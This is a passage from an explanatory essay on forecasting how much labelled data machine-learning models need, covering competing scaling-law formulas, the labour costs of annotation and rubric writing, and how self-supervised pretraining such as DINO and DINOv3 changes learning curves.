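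In these tests, the power law often greatly overestimated the data needed, whereas in the earlier vision tests it usually underestimated it. The S-shaped curve probably explains this difference. A power law fitted to the slow start of the curve will predict too little improvement, and one fitted to the steep middle will predict too much.

For CIFAR-10, the power law's predictions of accuracy were off by 6.7 points on average, but its estimate of the data needed was more than a thousand times too high. Additional rounds of collection can't correct such an overestimate, because the buyer has already collected too much data in the first round.

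Jain and colleagues solved most of this problem by limiting each round to sizes at which the formula's margin of error was at most five percentage points. In some of the worst cases, this limit mattered more than the new formula. For one dataset of aircraft pictures, the power law led to about 40 times the necessary data and the piecewise law to about 70 times. Limiting the rounds with the piecewise law reduced this to about twice the necessary data.

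### Formulas with more variables and more bends

Lucas and colleagues kept each network the same size, but a team that buys more data will often train a larger network too. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, predict the effect of both changes together. Once a model has moved beyond guessing, their formula is close to

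error = a n^(-α) + b m^(-β) + c

where m is the number of parameters in the model. They fitted it to ImageNet results from models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger combinations differed from the measured error by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For a model with 30% error, a difference of 4.5% is about 1.4 percentage points.

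This is a good result for nearly a tenfold increase in data, but it took about 20 small training runs. Overestimates and underestimates also cancel out in the average, so the typical error may be somewhat larger.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead tried to describe the slow start better. Their formula is

(error - floor) / (guessing error - error)^α = c n^(-β)

When α is 0, the formula is a power law with an error floor, and when α is 1, it is the S-curve whose middle can look logarithmic. On 72 image tests, it predicted better than three versions of the power law more than 70% of the time. In five translation tests, it was off by about 1 to 3%, while a power law without a floor was off by roughly 20%. But the predictions covered at most twice the amount of data used for fitting. The image tests also measured data by the number of images processed, counting repeats, so their results don't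 directly show what new labels would add.

The broken power law of Caballero and colleagues then did better on much the same image tests, giving the best predictions on 69% of them, while the S-shaped formula's share fell to 14%. On language tasks, the broken power law was best 75% of the time. These shares depend on which formulas are compared, and they don't show by how much the best formula won. On one test of bird species, for instance, only the broken power law counted as best, but both newer formulas were much more accurate than the power laws. The typical errors were about 9% for the power laws, 3% for the S-shaped formula and 2% for the broken power law.

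Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the broken power law to several variables at once, such as dataset size, model size and the number of training steps. The new formula was best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and eight of nine language tasks. Most of the formulas it was compared with were simplified versions of itself, and the two independent ones were never best on any task. The comparison therefore supports the added parts of the formula, but is a limited test against other approaches.

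These three comparisons show that formulas allowing for a slow start or a later bend in the curve tend to predict better than a plain power law. None of the comparisons included the logarithm, so they don't show whether a logarithmic forecast would have done better or worse.

### Bends that no formula can foresee

The 2026 study also tested how early a formula can predict a change in the curve. A small network had to learn which four of 40 binary inputs determined the answer, a task on which it makes no visible progress for hundreds of steps and then improves. Caballero and colleagues next simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaged over unlimited training runs. Even then, they could predict the curve after a bend only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

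If accuracy follows an S-curve, as Whisper's translation scores seemed to, measurements from the middle of the curve are a poor guide to when it will level off, which is a serious problem for logarithmic forecasts.

Some learning curves also get worse as data grows. *LCDB 1.1* contains curves measured at closely spaced data sizes for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets, most of them tables of numbers or categories. In about 14% of the curves, the error rises at some point as data is added, or starts falling faster after slowing down, by more than chance can explain. This is almost twice the earlier estimate. Some curves recover after getting worse, others don't, and a few improve suddenly.

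The rate depends strongly on the method. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 5% for logistic regression and 28% for a standard neural network. These datasets are much smaller than the image and speech collections, and the curves of large networks may be smoother. But researchers usually train large networks on only a handful of dataset sizes, so they would miss a short rise in error between two sizes.

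None of the four formulas tested on the vision tasks can describe a curve that gets worse and then recovers. A broken power law can, but it needs measurements near the turning point. *LCDB 1.1* notes that using fitted formulas to choose between methods often works no better than picking the method with the best score on the largest dataset tried so far.

### How far ahead to trust a forecast

The vision experiments give the clearest evidence on the four simple formulas. The next table shows the lowest and highest typical errors across tasks, in points. The last column leaves out PASCAL VOC, where predictions covered at most a fivefold increase in data.

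| Formula | Predicting up to twice the data | Predicting up to ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.4 to 6.0 | 2.8 to 39.0 |
| Logarithm | 0.3 to 5.4 | 0.8 to 32.3 |
| Arctan | 0.4 to 2.4 | 2.3 to 13.4 |
| Algebraic root | 0.4 to 3.7 | 1.5 to 60.1 |

A logarithmic fit usually gives a reasonable forecast of accuracy when the dataset doubles. When the dataset grows tenfold, the forecast can be good on one task and useless on another, and nothing in the fit reliably shows which it will be. The same caution seems to apply to much larger datasets, because the accuracy of Google's Vision Transformers fell well short of a logarithmic line at 3 billion images.

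More elaborate formulas have sometimes extrapolated further. The formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues held over 0.9 orders of magnitude of data. Caballero and colleagues show broken power laws predicting more than one order of magnitude ahead, and their successor formula did so for several variables at once, though on the artificial task with 40 inputs.

The longest test with labelled images covered 2.3 tenfold increases in dataset size. Jain and colleagues fitted the piecewise law to at most 250 CIFAR-10 images and predicted accuracy on up to 50,000, with an average error of 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100, across two tenfold increases, the error was 6.1 points, hardly better than the power law's 6.5. On a dataset of car models, it was 17 points. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore not a reason to trust the piecewise law that far beyond the fitted data on a new task.

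Many published forecasts extrapolate further than this evidence supports. For instance, the estimate that a reward model would need 17 million comparisons is about 200 times its starting point, and no test of competing formulas has shown the logarithm to be reliable over that large an increase.

Buyers can test the formulas on their own task. They can train on several subsets of their data, each larger than the last by the same factor, then fit each formula to all the results except the one from the largest subset and check which best predicts that result. If the largest subset is twice the size of the next largest, the check supports a forecast for about one more doubling of the data. They can then refit the chosen formula to all the results.

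It also helps to compare several formulas that pass this check. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most forecasting methods give a single curve with no margin of error. Disagreement between formulas is at least a rough sign of how uncertain the forecast is. If one formula implies that 50,000 more labels are needed and another implies a million, buying 50,000 and measuring again will usually be safer than choosing between the formulas in advance.

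## What the trend costs in human labelling

If we know how long each label takes, we can convert a forecast of how many labels a model needs into working time. In a driving example from Lucas and colleagues, 100,000 street images show ten cars each and an annotator needs 15 to 40 seconds per car, so the work takes 170 to 460 days of round-the-clock labelling. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about two years at the faster speed and five and a half at the slower one.

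### Two tenfold steps

Suppose a model trained on those images scores 60%, and ten times as many images raise the score to 65%. A logarithmic law and a power law can both fit these two results, but they imply different numbers of images for higher scores. The table gives the number of images needed for each score and the years of full-time work needed to label them at 15 seconds per car. At 40 seconds per car, the work would take 2.7 times as long.

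| Score | Logarithmic law | Power law, no floor | Power law, 20% error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100,000 images, 2 years | 100,000 images, 2 years | 100,000 images, 2 years |
| 65% | 1 million, 21 years | 1 million, 21 years | 1 million, 21 years |
| 70% | 10 million, 210 years | 14 million, 300 years | 26 million, 530 years |
| 75% | 100 million, 2,100 years | 331 million, 6,900 years | 6.6 billion, 137,000 years |

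A second tenfold increase, to 10 million images, would bring the score to 70% under the logarithmic law, 69.4% under the plain power law and 68.8% under the power law with a floor. These scores are close, but the costs of reaching 70% differ much more. At $10 an hour, labelling would cost $4.2 million, $5.9 million and $10.7 million respectively. Reaching 75% would cost $42 million, $138 million and $2.7 billion.

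The steepness of the curve can matter as much as its shape. With the exponent of 0.309 that Baidu's team measured on ImageNet, the same 21 years of work for the first tenfold increase in labelled data would have raised the score from 60% to 80%.

### Hours and prices for COCO and ImageNet

For COCO, eight people looked at each of 328,000 images and marked which types of object it contained, which took about 20,000 hours. Eight people then put a cross on every object, which took another 10,000 hours. Outlining 2.5 million objects took more than 22 hours per thousand, or at least 55,000 hours in total. The stages described in *Microsoft COCO* add up to about 85,000 hours, or 16 minutes per image. This is more than the usual figure of 70,000 hours, probably because the team later had more people look at each image.

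*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports what the simplest part of this work cost. In January 2022, 662 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, took four days to mark the types of object in 82,783 COCO images. They earned $2 for every 20 images, which typically took 12 minutes, so they made $9.92 an hour. Including Amazon's 20% fee, the researchers spent $9,936, or 12 cents an image.

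At that hourly rate, all of COCO's labels would cost about $1 million. The full version of ImageNet is much larger, with more than 14 million images, but most of its labels only name an object. Labelling each image once at 12 cents would cost about $1.7 million and take 140,000 hours. This estimate is rough because ImageNet's annotators did a somewhat different task.

These sums are small for a large company, and so is the cost of the next tenfold increase. In the experiments of He and colleagues, detectors were still gaining about nine points of mAP per tenfold increase in data at the top of the range. Going from COCO's 118,000 training images to 1.18 million would cost about $3.3 million. Even if the gain per tenfold increase halved again, this would add four or five points. The tenfold increase after that would cost $33 million and probably add fewer points.

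### The argument for a limit

Under a logarithmic law with b = 5, gaining five points each year takes ten times as many labels as the year before. Computing gets cheaper over time, but human labour generally doesn't, so spending on labels must also grow about tenfold each year. In the driving example, a score of 90% would take 100 billion images and about two million years of full-time work, costing $42 billion at $10 an hour. No buyer can keep multiplying its budget by ten, so progress that depends on human annotation must eventually stall.

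On a fixed yearly labelling budget, progress slows but doesn't stop, because old labels remain usable. A buyer has ten times as many labels after ten years as after one, and accuracy rises five points over those nine years. The next five points take another 90 years.

The arithmetic is correct wherever the logarithmic law holds. But the argument also depends on the assumptions that each label takes as much human time as the last, that buyers can't choose more useful examples, and that the value of another point of accuracy doesn't rise as fast as its cost. There is evidence against each assumption, though some of it is weaker than it first appears.

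### Labels made with a machine's help

*Segment Anything* (2023) describes how a team at Meta produced 1.1 billion outlines of objects, called masks, on 11 million images. The team first trained a model on existing public datasets. Professional annotators then clicked on objects, the model drew masks, and the annotators corrected them with a brush and an eraser. The team retrained the model six times on the new masks, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14, compared with about a minute and a half for a mask in the COCO dataset.

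After collecting 4.3 million masks in this way, the team had the model fill in the objects it detected with high confidence while annotators outlined the rest. The time per mask went back up to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder. This stage added 5.9 million masks. Finally, the model generated masks without annotators, starting from a grid of 1,024 points on each image. It kept only masks that had high predicted accuracy and barely changed when the team adjusted the model's threshold.

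The reported times imply at most about 100,000 hours of annotation, not much more than COCO took. At COCO's speed, drawing 1.1 billion masks by hand would have taken 24 million hours. This is the clearest evidence that the number of labels can grow several hundredfold without a similar increase in human work.

But these labels are simpler than COCO's. They show where an object is without naming it, so a model can't learn from them to tell a car from a van. A model's own labels can also pass on its mistakes. In Banko and Brill's experiment, adding too much automatically labelled text lowered accuracy.

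When people still check each label, the savings are smaller and vary by task. *SAM 2* (2024) reports that outlining objects in video took 37.8 seconds per frame with a model that treated each frame separately, and 4.5 seconds with one that followed objects from frame to frame. In *SurgSLOT* (2025), one annotator outlined 200 surgical instruments at 3 per minute by hand and 26 per minute with a model's help. In *SAM 3* (2025), a model's suggestions made video annotation 40% slower. This was partly because annotators found 9% more objects, but each object still took about a quarter longer.

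A ninefold speed-up in labelling raises accuracy almost as much as a tenfold budget would, by nearly five points when b is 5, but it does so only once. To cancel out the logarithmic law, the human time per label would have to keep falling by the same factor for every further gain of that size. In Meta's project, the time per label fell while the objects were easy and rose again when only the hard ones were left.

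### Choosing what to label

Another way to save money is to stop buying examples that teach the model little. Data pruning removes such examples from a dataset. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) argues from theory that, with a good enough ranking of examples, the error could fall exponentially as the pruned dataset grows, instead of following a power law. Under an exponential law, if 100,000 extra examples halve the error, another 100,000 halve it again. In tests on ImageNet and two sets of smaller images, the error fell faster than a power law.

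Pruning a labelled dataset saves training time but not labelling costs, because someone has already paid for the discarded labels. To spend less on labels, a buyer needs a way to rank images before they are labelled. "Beyond neural scaling laws" compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet and also developed one that needs no labels, takes little compute and performed about as well as the best methods that use labels.

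A later study, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), is less encouraging. It examines methods that score each example and use the scores to decide which to keep. Performance dropped significantly when these methods kept 30% of the data or less, where pruning was supposed to help most. The study concludes that such methods can't beat the power law. A likely reason is that a small set of high-scoring examples no longer resembles the cases the model will be used on. A buyer who could safely skip 70% of the labels would still pay less than a third of the price. That saving would be worth about 2.6 points when b is 5, but it wouldn't grow with the dataset.

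In active learning, the model selects the unlabelled examples that people should label next after each round of training, for instance those for which its predictions are least certain. Researchers usually fix the labelling budget and measure how much accuracy the selection adds, sometimes with a focus on rare categories. Lucas and colleagues mostly used random samples, but their conclusions about estimating data needs still held when they tried active learning, so it may lower the cost of labelling without making that cost easier to predict.

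The long-tail explanation of the logarithmic curve shows how much labelling an ideal choice of examples could save. In the earlier case, a model needed 12 million random examples to learn 100,000 concepts. Picking exactly ten examples of every concept would reduce that to one million.

But if this buyer starts with the most common concepts, the curve keeps its slope. With perfect selection, learning the first m concepts takes 10m labels instead of about 121m, so reaching any given score takes about one-twelfth as many labels. The share of test cases covered still grows with the logarithm of m, so each further tenfold increase in labels still adds 19 points. In practice the saving would be smaller, because someone has to find the rare examples before anyone can label them. Better selection could change the slope only if some concepts helped the model learn others, which this simple calculation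 leaves out.

### What another point is worth

The rising cost of each point may be justified if its value rises too. Lucas and colleagues note that a detector may need a minimum score before anyone can use it where safety is at stake. A detector one point short of that minimum is useless for this purpose, so the last point can be worth more than all the earlier ones together.

Even without a minimum accuracy, a gain of one percentage point removes a larger share of the mistakes when accuracy is already high. Going from 60% to 61% removes one mistake in 40, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. This matters when people have to find and repair each mistake, or when a task has many steps that must all succeed.

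The number of uses also affects how many images are worth labelling. Suppose a company runs the driving model on a billion objects a year and each mistake costs ten cents. One point of accuracy saves $1 million a year. Under the logarithmic law, with labour at $10 an hour, the next point costs about $240,000 when the company has a million labelled images and $2.4 million when it has 10 million. If the labelling must pay for itself within a year, the company should stop at about 4 million images. A company with ten times as many uses should continue to 41 million, which adds five points of accuracy.

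The limit therefore rises as people use models more, but only by five points for each tenfold increase in use. High stakes can justify a very expensive label, but the cost of labelling still grows exponentially.

### From naming objects to writing rubrics

In 2026, much of the money goes to a different kind of work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about people who train AI systems, follows a former journalist on a project run by Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Horgan (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, quotes a November recruiting email from Mercor that describes similar work.

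Software can check whether a program runs, so a model can learn to code by trial and error. Software can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, and AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging such work. A rubric can score any number of attempts, whereas an ordinary label gives the answer to one example. Rubrics therefore weaken the link between human hours and training examples, and the argument for a limit depends on that link.

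Labelling now costs much more per hour. The former journalist saw copywriting work at $45 an hour or more. Recruiters offer up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The top rate is 40 times what the COCO annotators earned in 2022. If each of the 17 million comparisons that the Anthropic formula requires for 80% accuracy took five minutes, they would cost $64 million in total at $45 an hour and $570 million at $400.

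### Who is spending, and how much

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. The Information reported this from a financial document, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At June's rate, Mercor's revenue would be $2 billion a year. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor passes on roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

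Mercor says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). The two accounts roughly agree, since two thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day. At the 2022 price of 12 cents each, $4 million a day would buy about 33 million simple image labels.

A competitor, Snorkel AI, has grown even faster from a smaller base. Its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026), which draws on a Reuters interview with the chief executive, Alex Ratner. In September the company announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Snorkel AI, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the same article, estimates that each leading AI lab spends about $1 billion a year on human training data. China's six largest labs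 together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Snorkel began by selling software and now sells finished datasets and practice environments, which simulate workplaces where AI agents can attempt tasks. Its experts design the scenarios and scoring standards, while AI models do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026). Ratner expects people to be involved in all of the labs' data for the foreseeable future, but also expects all of it to need automation. Coding is among the fields with the strongest demand for Snorkel's data, so people are still needed to devise tasks even where automatic tests can check the results.

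Mercor is doing something similar. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody plans to spend the money on evaluations, further training of existing models and more practice environments.

### Does rising spending mean high returns?

The spending shows that the best-funded buyers still think human expertise is worth paying for, at much higher hourly rates than before. This is evidence against the claim that annotation has already become too expensive to be useful. It doesn't show that returns are constant, because budgets would also grow rapidly under a logarithmic law if buyers insisted on steady progress. If b is 5 and prices don't change, growing the budget by 70% a year yields a gain of only about 1.2 points a year.

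Revenue is also a poor measure of the number of labels. It rises when a company hires lawyers instead of copywriters, even if they produce no more labels, and it includes evaluations, which measure a model without necessarily improving it. Some of the growth may also come from customers switching suppliers. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then a leading supplier, for $14.3 billion in 2025, Scale's other customers began looking for alternatives.

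Valuations are even less informative about the cost of labelling, since they reflect investors' hopes. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* is about a company with just $30 million in orders.

A lab could measure the returns directly by training copies of one model on a tenth, a third and all of the expert work it has bought, then testing them on the same unseen tasks. It would also need to record the hours spent on each portion, because otherwise a rubric that took a lawyer a day would count the same as a label that took an anonymous worker half a minute.

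## Learning without labels, the argument and its test

If each further point of accuracy takes several times as many labels as the last, one alternative is to learn from unlabelled data. In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict one part or view of the data from another, so the training targets come from the data itself. Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) argued for this approach from the logarithmic law in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*. They wrote that even with hundreds of millions of images, performance grows "only log-linearly" with labelled data, so the supply of labels had become a bottleneck. Without the need for labels, they argued, researchers could easily go from a million images to billions.

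Sun and colleagues had already predicted "a bright future" for self-supervised learning, for a slightly different reason. In their experiment, the large amount of data seemed to make up for wrong labels. If accuracy keeps rising when a fifth of the labels are wrong, the images may matter more than the labels.

Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra argued more broadly in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that nobody can label everything in the world, and that some tasks, such as translating rare languages, will never have many labelled examples. A small child can recognise cows after seeing a few drawings, and people learn to drive in about 20 hours, because they already know so much about how the world works. LeCun and Misra hoped self-supervised learning would give models similar background knowledge, so that each new task would need only a few labels.

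The argument from the logarithmic law has a gap, because the curves Goyal and colleagues had in mind came from web and Instagram images whose labels were already free. Annotation was not the bottleneck in those experiments. If accuracy also grows with the logarithm of the number of unlabelled images, each further point will still take several times as many images and the computing to process them. Whether self-supervision helps therefore depends on how accuracy grows with unlabelled data and on how many human labels a pretrained model then needs.

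### Jigsaw puzzles on 100 million photographs

Goyal and colleagues tested two tasks that turn any photograph into a question with a known answer. In one, a network receives nine pieces of a picture in shuffled order and identifies which of 2,000 possible orders was used. In the other, it predicts the colours of a grey picture. They trained networks on 1, 10, 50 and 100 million Flickr photographs, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on their outputs to name the objects in PASCAL VOC pictures.

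Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of photographs, the same kind of curve that self-supervision was supposed to avoid. As with labelled images, the larger network gained more from additional data. It also gained more from harder puzzles. Raising the number of possible orders from 100 to 10,000 added 5 points for the 50-layer network and 1.9 for the much smaller AlexNet.

Even with the larger collections, self-supervised networks did worse than those trained on labels. The best jigsaw network scored 71.9 mAP on PASCAL VOC, compared with 88.0 for one trained on ImageNet's labels. On scene recognition, the gap between self-supervised and supervised networks was about 20 points with all the labelled examples and 30 points with one per category. LeCun and Misra hoped for the opposite, since background knowledge should help most when labels are scarce.

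Self-supervision did better at predicting which way each surface in a room was facing, a task that doesn't involve naming things. The jigsaw network was accurate to within 11.25 degrees on 44.6% of pixels, compared with 36.1% for the network trained on ImageNet's labels. Solving jigsaws seems to teach a network about shape and position but little about categories.

In *ClusterFit*, Yan, Misra and colleagues (2019) found that all free training signals have this problem to some degree. They took a network trained on a billion Instagram images with hashtags, sorted images into groups with similar outputs, and trained a new network to predict the groups. Accuracy at recognising plant and animal species rose from 43.9% to 49.7%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.5%. The same method raised the ImageNet accuracy of networks trained on puzzles by 7 to 9 points. Grouping discards some of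 what a network learned only for its original task, and the networks trained on puzzles had apparently learned more of this.

### How self-distillation works

Self-supervised learning succeeded with text years before it did with images. LeCun and Misra explain that a model predicting a missing word can assign a probability to every word in the vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible patch of an image. One solution is to compare two views of the same image instead of predicting missing pixels.

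*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced a widely used method of this kind, DINO, which trains two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. *Self-Supervised Learning of Phenotypic Representations from Cell Images with Weak Labels* (2022) describes the usual set-up, with two large crops and eight small ones cut from each picture. The student processes all ten crops, and the teacher only the two large ones.

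For each crop, a network produces a score for each of many unnamed categories. It divides the scores by a number called the temperature and converts them into probabilities. The student then adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = -Σ (teacher's probability) × log(student's probability)

where the sum runs over the categories and the two networks have processed different crops. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Nobody tells the networks what the categories should be. But a student that has only a crop of an ear can match the teacher's output for the whole dog only if it has learned that the two belong together.

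The teacher changes too. After each step, its parameters become

teacher = m × teacher + (1 - m) × student

with m slightly below 1. The teacher is therefore a running average of recent versions of the student, which makes it a steadier target than the latest version alone.

The two networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every picture, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, so that no category can score highest for every picture. It also gives the teacher a low temperature, which stops it from spreading its probabilities evenly. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 0.2.

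Researchers use human labels only afterwards, to train a classifier on the frozen network's outputs. With a single added layer, DINO reached 80.1% on ImageNet, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). It had also learned to separate objects from their backgrounds. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that the areas the network focused on overlapped with the true outlines of objects by 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a similar network trained with labels.

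In 2021, pretraining with free, weak labels such as hashtags still had an advantage over self-supervised pretraining. That year Meta's SEER, a network with a billion parameters, reached 84.2% on ImageNet after self-supervised pretraining on a billion Instagram images and fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels. Mahajan and colleagues had reached the same accuracy three years earlier by using hashtags as labels, with about as many Instagram images and a network a fifth of the size, though the two networks also differed in design.

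### What pretraining does to the labelled-data curve

Pretraining could raise the labelled-data curve by the same amount everywhere, or it could make the curve steeper or flatter. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, provide a way to tell these apart. At OpenAI, they trained language models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much more code a new model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. When the amount of code was small, this followed

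extra data = k D^α N^β

where D is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

The next table applies this formula to a model with 100 million parameters.

| Python characters for fine-tuning | Extra data that pretraining is worth | Extra data divided by actual data |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 165 million | 1,650 |
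| 1 million | 250 million | 250 |
| 10 million | 379 million | 38 |

When there is little code to train on, pretraining has the same effect as adding far more of it. But a hundredfold increase in actual code, from 100,000 characters to 10 million, raises the total of actual and extra data only about 2.4 times.

The same reasoning applies to the logarithmic law. Suppose accuracy grows by b points for each tenfold increase in the total. As long as most of the total comes from pretraining, ten times as much task data multiplies the total by only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so accuracy rises by 0.18b points. If b is 5, a tenfold increase in task data adds 0.9 points instead of 5. Pretraining raises the curve and flattens it, because the model has already learned much of what the first examples would have taught it.

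*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula with a different implication:

loss = (G + A p^(-α)) f^(-β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Pretraining shrinks the term in brackets but doesn't change the exponent β. It therefore has the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by a constant factor,

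((G + A) / (G + A p^(-α)))^(1/β)

Under a logarithmic law, a constant factor adds the same number of points at every dataset size and doesn't change the slope. If G is above zero, even unlimited pretraining can't raise the factor above ((G + A)/G)^(1/β), so pretraining never fully replaces task data.

The curve flattens under only one of the formulas, and neither makes it steeper. Hernandez and colleagues caution that they tested only Python and that their task data was unlabelled, so the result might not apply to human labels.

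Speech recognition gives some evidence with real labels. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) pretrained a model on 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings. Its word error rate on clear audiobook recordings was 4.8% with ten minutes of transcribed speech and 1.8% with 960 hours. Using 5,760 times as many labels removed about 62% of the errors, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.11. At the exponent of 0.30 that Baidu's team measured for speech models trained from scratch, the same increase would have removed 92%. Part of this difference may come from an error floor, since an error rate of 1.8% leaves little room for improvement. But to make so few errors after ten minutes of transcripts, the model must have learned most of what it needed from unlabelled speech.

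### When labels are plentiful

Labelled-data curves for object detection flatten in the same way and can cross. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on 20%, 50% and 100% of COCO's 118,000 labelled images. The table shows mAP for different starting points.

| Training method | 20% of labels | 50% | 100% | Gain from five times the labels |
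|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 30.7 | 39.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 33.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 10.0 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet and 300 million unlabelled images | 35.9 | 39.9 | 43.8 | 7.9 |
| From scratch, with self-training | 34.1 | 41.4 | 45.6 | 11.5 |

Better pretraining helped more when labels were scarce, and additional labels then improved results less. With all of COCO, both pretrained detectors did worse than the one trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues saw a similar effect in their smallest models. With more than about 100 million characters of code to train on, the pretrained models did worse than those trained from scratch. They suggest that pretraining can leave a model in a state that is hard to change with further training.

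The pretraining in this table used ImageNet's labels, but pretraining without labels was no better. When Zoph and colleagues started a smaller detector from a network trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, it scored 0.7 points lower on the full dataset than when trained from scratch, the same drop as with supervised pretraining. They did not test SimCLR on the smaller subsets, where it might have helped.

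These results also depended on strong data augmentation, which randomly resizes and alters the training pictures. With only simple flips and crops, ImageNet pretraining still added 0.3 points on the full dataset. Augmentation gets more out of each human label, so it probably reduces the need for pretraining much as extra labels do.

Self-training was the only method that helped at every size. A detector trained on COCO's labels draws boxes on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, and a second detector learns from both sets of boxes. The second detector is therefore trained for detection on the ImageNet pictures too, whereas pretraining to classify pictures may discard information about where objects are, which a detector needs.

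The benefit was still modest. Judging from the scores without pretraining, self-training helped about as much as 40% more labels would have when the detector was trained on a fifth of COCO, and about as much as 30% more when it was trained on half. That is useful, but far smaller than the factor of 1,650 in the Python example. Pretraining remained essential when labels were very scarce. On a segmentation task with only 1,500 labelled pictures, Zoph and colleagues scored 41.5 without it and more than 85 with it.

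### DINOv3 and its weakly supervised rivals

By 2025, self-supervised networks had nearly caught up on classification and were far ahead on some other tasks. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters. They selected 1.7 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram images, then added images similar to those in chosen research datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. The training combined DINO's objective with a second one, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden parts of a picture.

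The table compares DINOv3 with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with two networks trained on captioned images (Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder). In each test, the team froze the network and trained a simple layer on labelled examples.

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet, corrected labels | 89.9 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
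| ObjectNet, accuracy | 66.4 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021), accuracy | 86.1 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k), overlap | 49.5 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Depth (NYUv2), error, lower is better | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.494 | 0.590 |

On corrected ImageNet labels, the three newest networks are almost equally accurate. DINOv3's large lead in segmentation and depth estimation fits the older jigsaw result, since captions rarely describe exactly where things are.

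The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels. DINOv3 has more than three times as many parameters as Perception Encoder. The two models it is compared with each trained on more than 40 billion image-caption pairs, while DINOv3's main training stage processed about 4 billion images, counting repeats. A tenth of its training steps used pictures from ImageNet's training set. DINOv3 never received their labels, but people had chosen those pictures to show particular objects clearly.

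Long training also caused a problem for DINOv3. Classification kept improving over a million steps, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000, and in the large network it fell below its early level. The network's outputs for different parts of a picture were becoming too similar. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this by training the network to keep the pattern of similarities between parts close to that of an earlier version of itself, which raised the ADE20k segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7. Without this correction, more training would have appeared harmful on a learning curve for segmentation.

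Pretraining without labels made human labels more useful, but the best object detector built on DINOv3 still needed them. The team froze the network and trained a detector with 100 million parameters on top of it, using the human-labelled boxes in COCO and in Objects365, a larger dataset. The detector scored 66.1 mAP on COCO, slightly ahead of the best earlier systems.

### The learning curves for unlabelled images

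Siméoni and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes with the number of different images, so DINOv3 can't show whether the logarithmic law holds for unlabelled data. Two other studies come closer to showing this.

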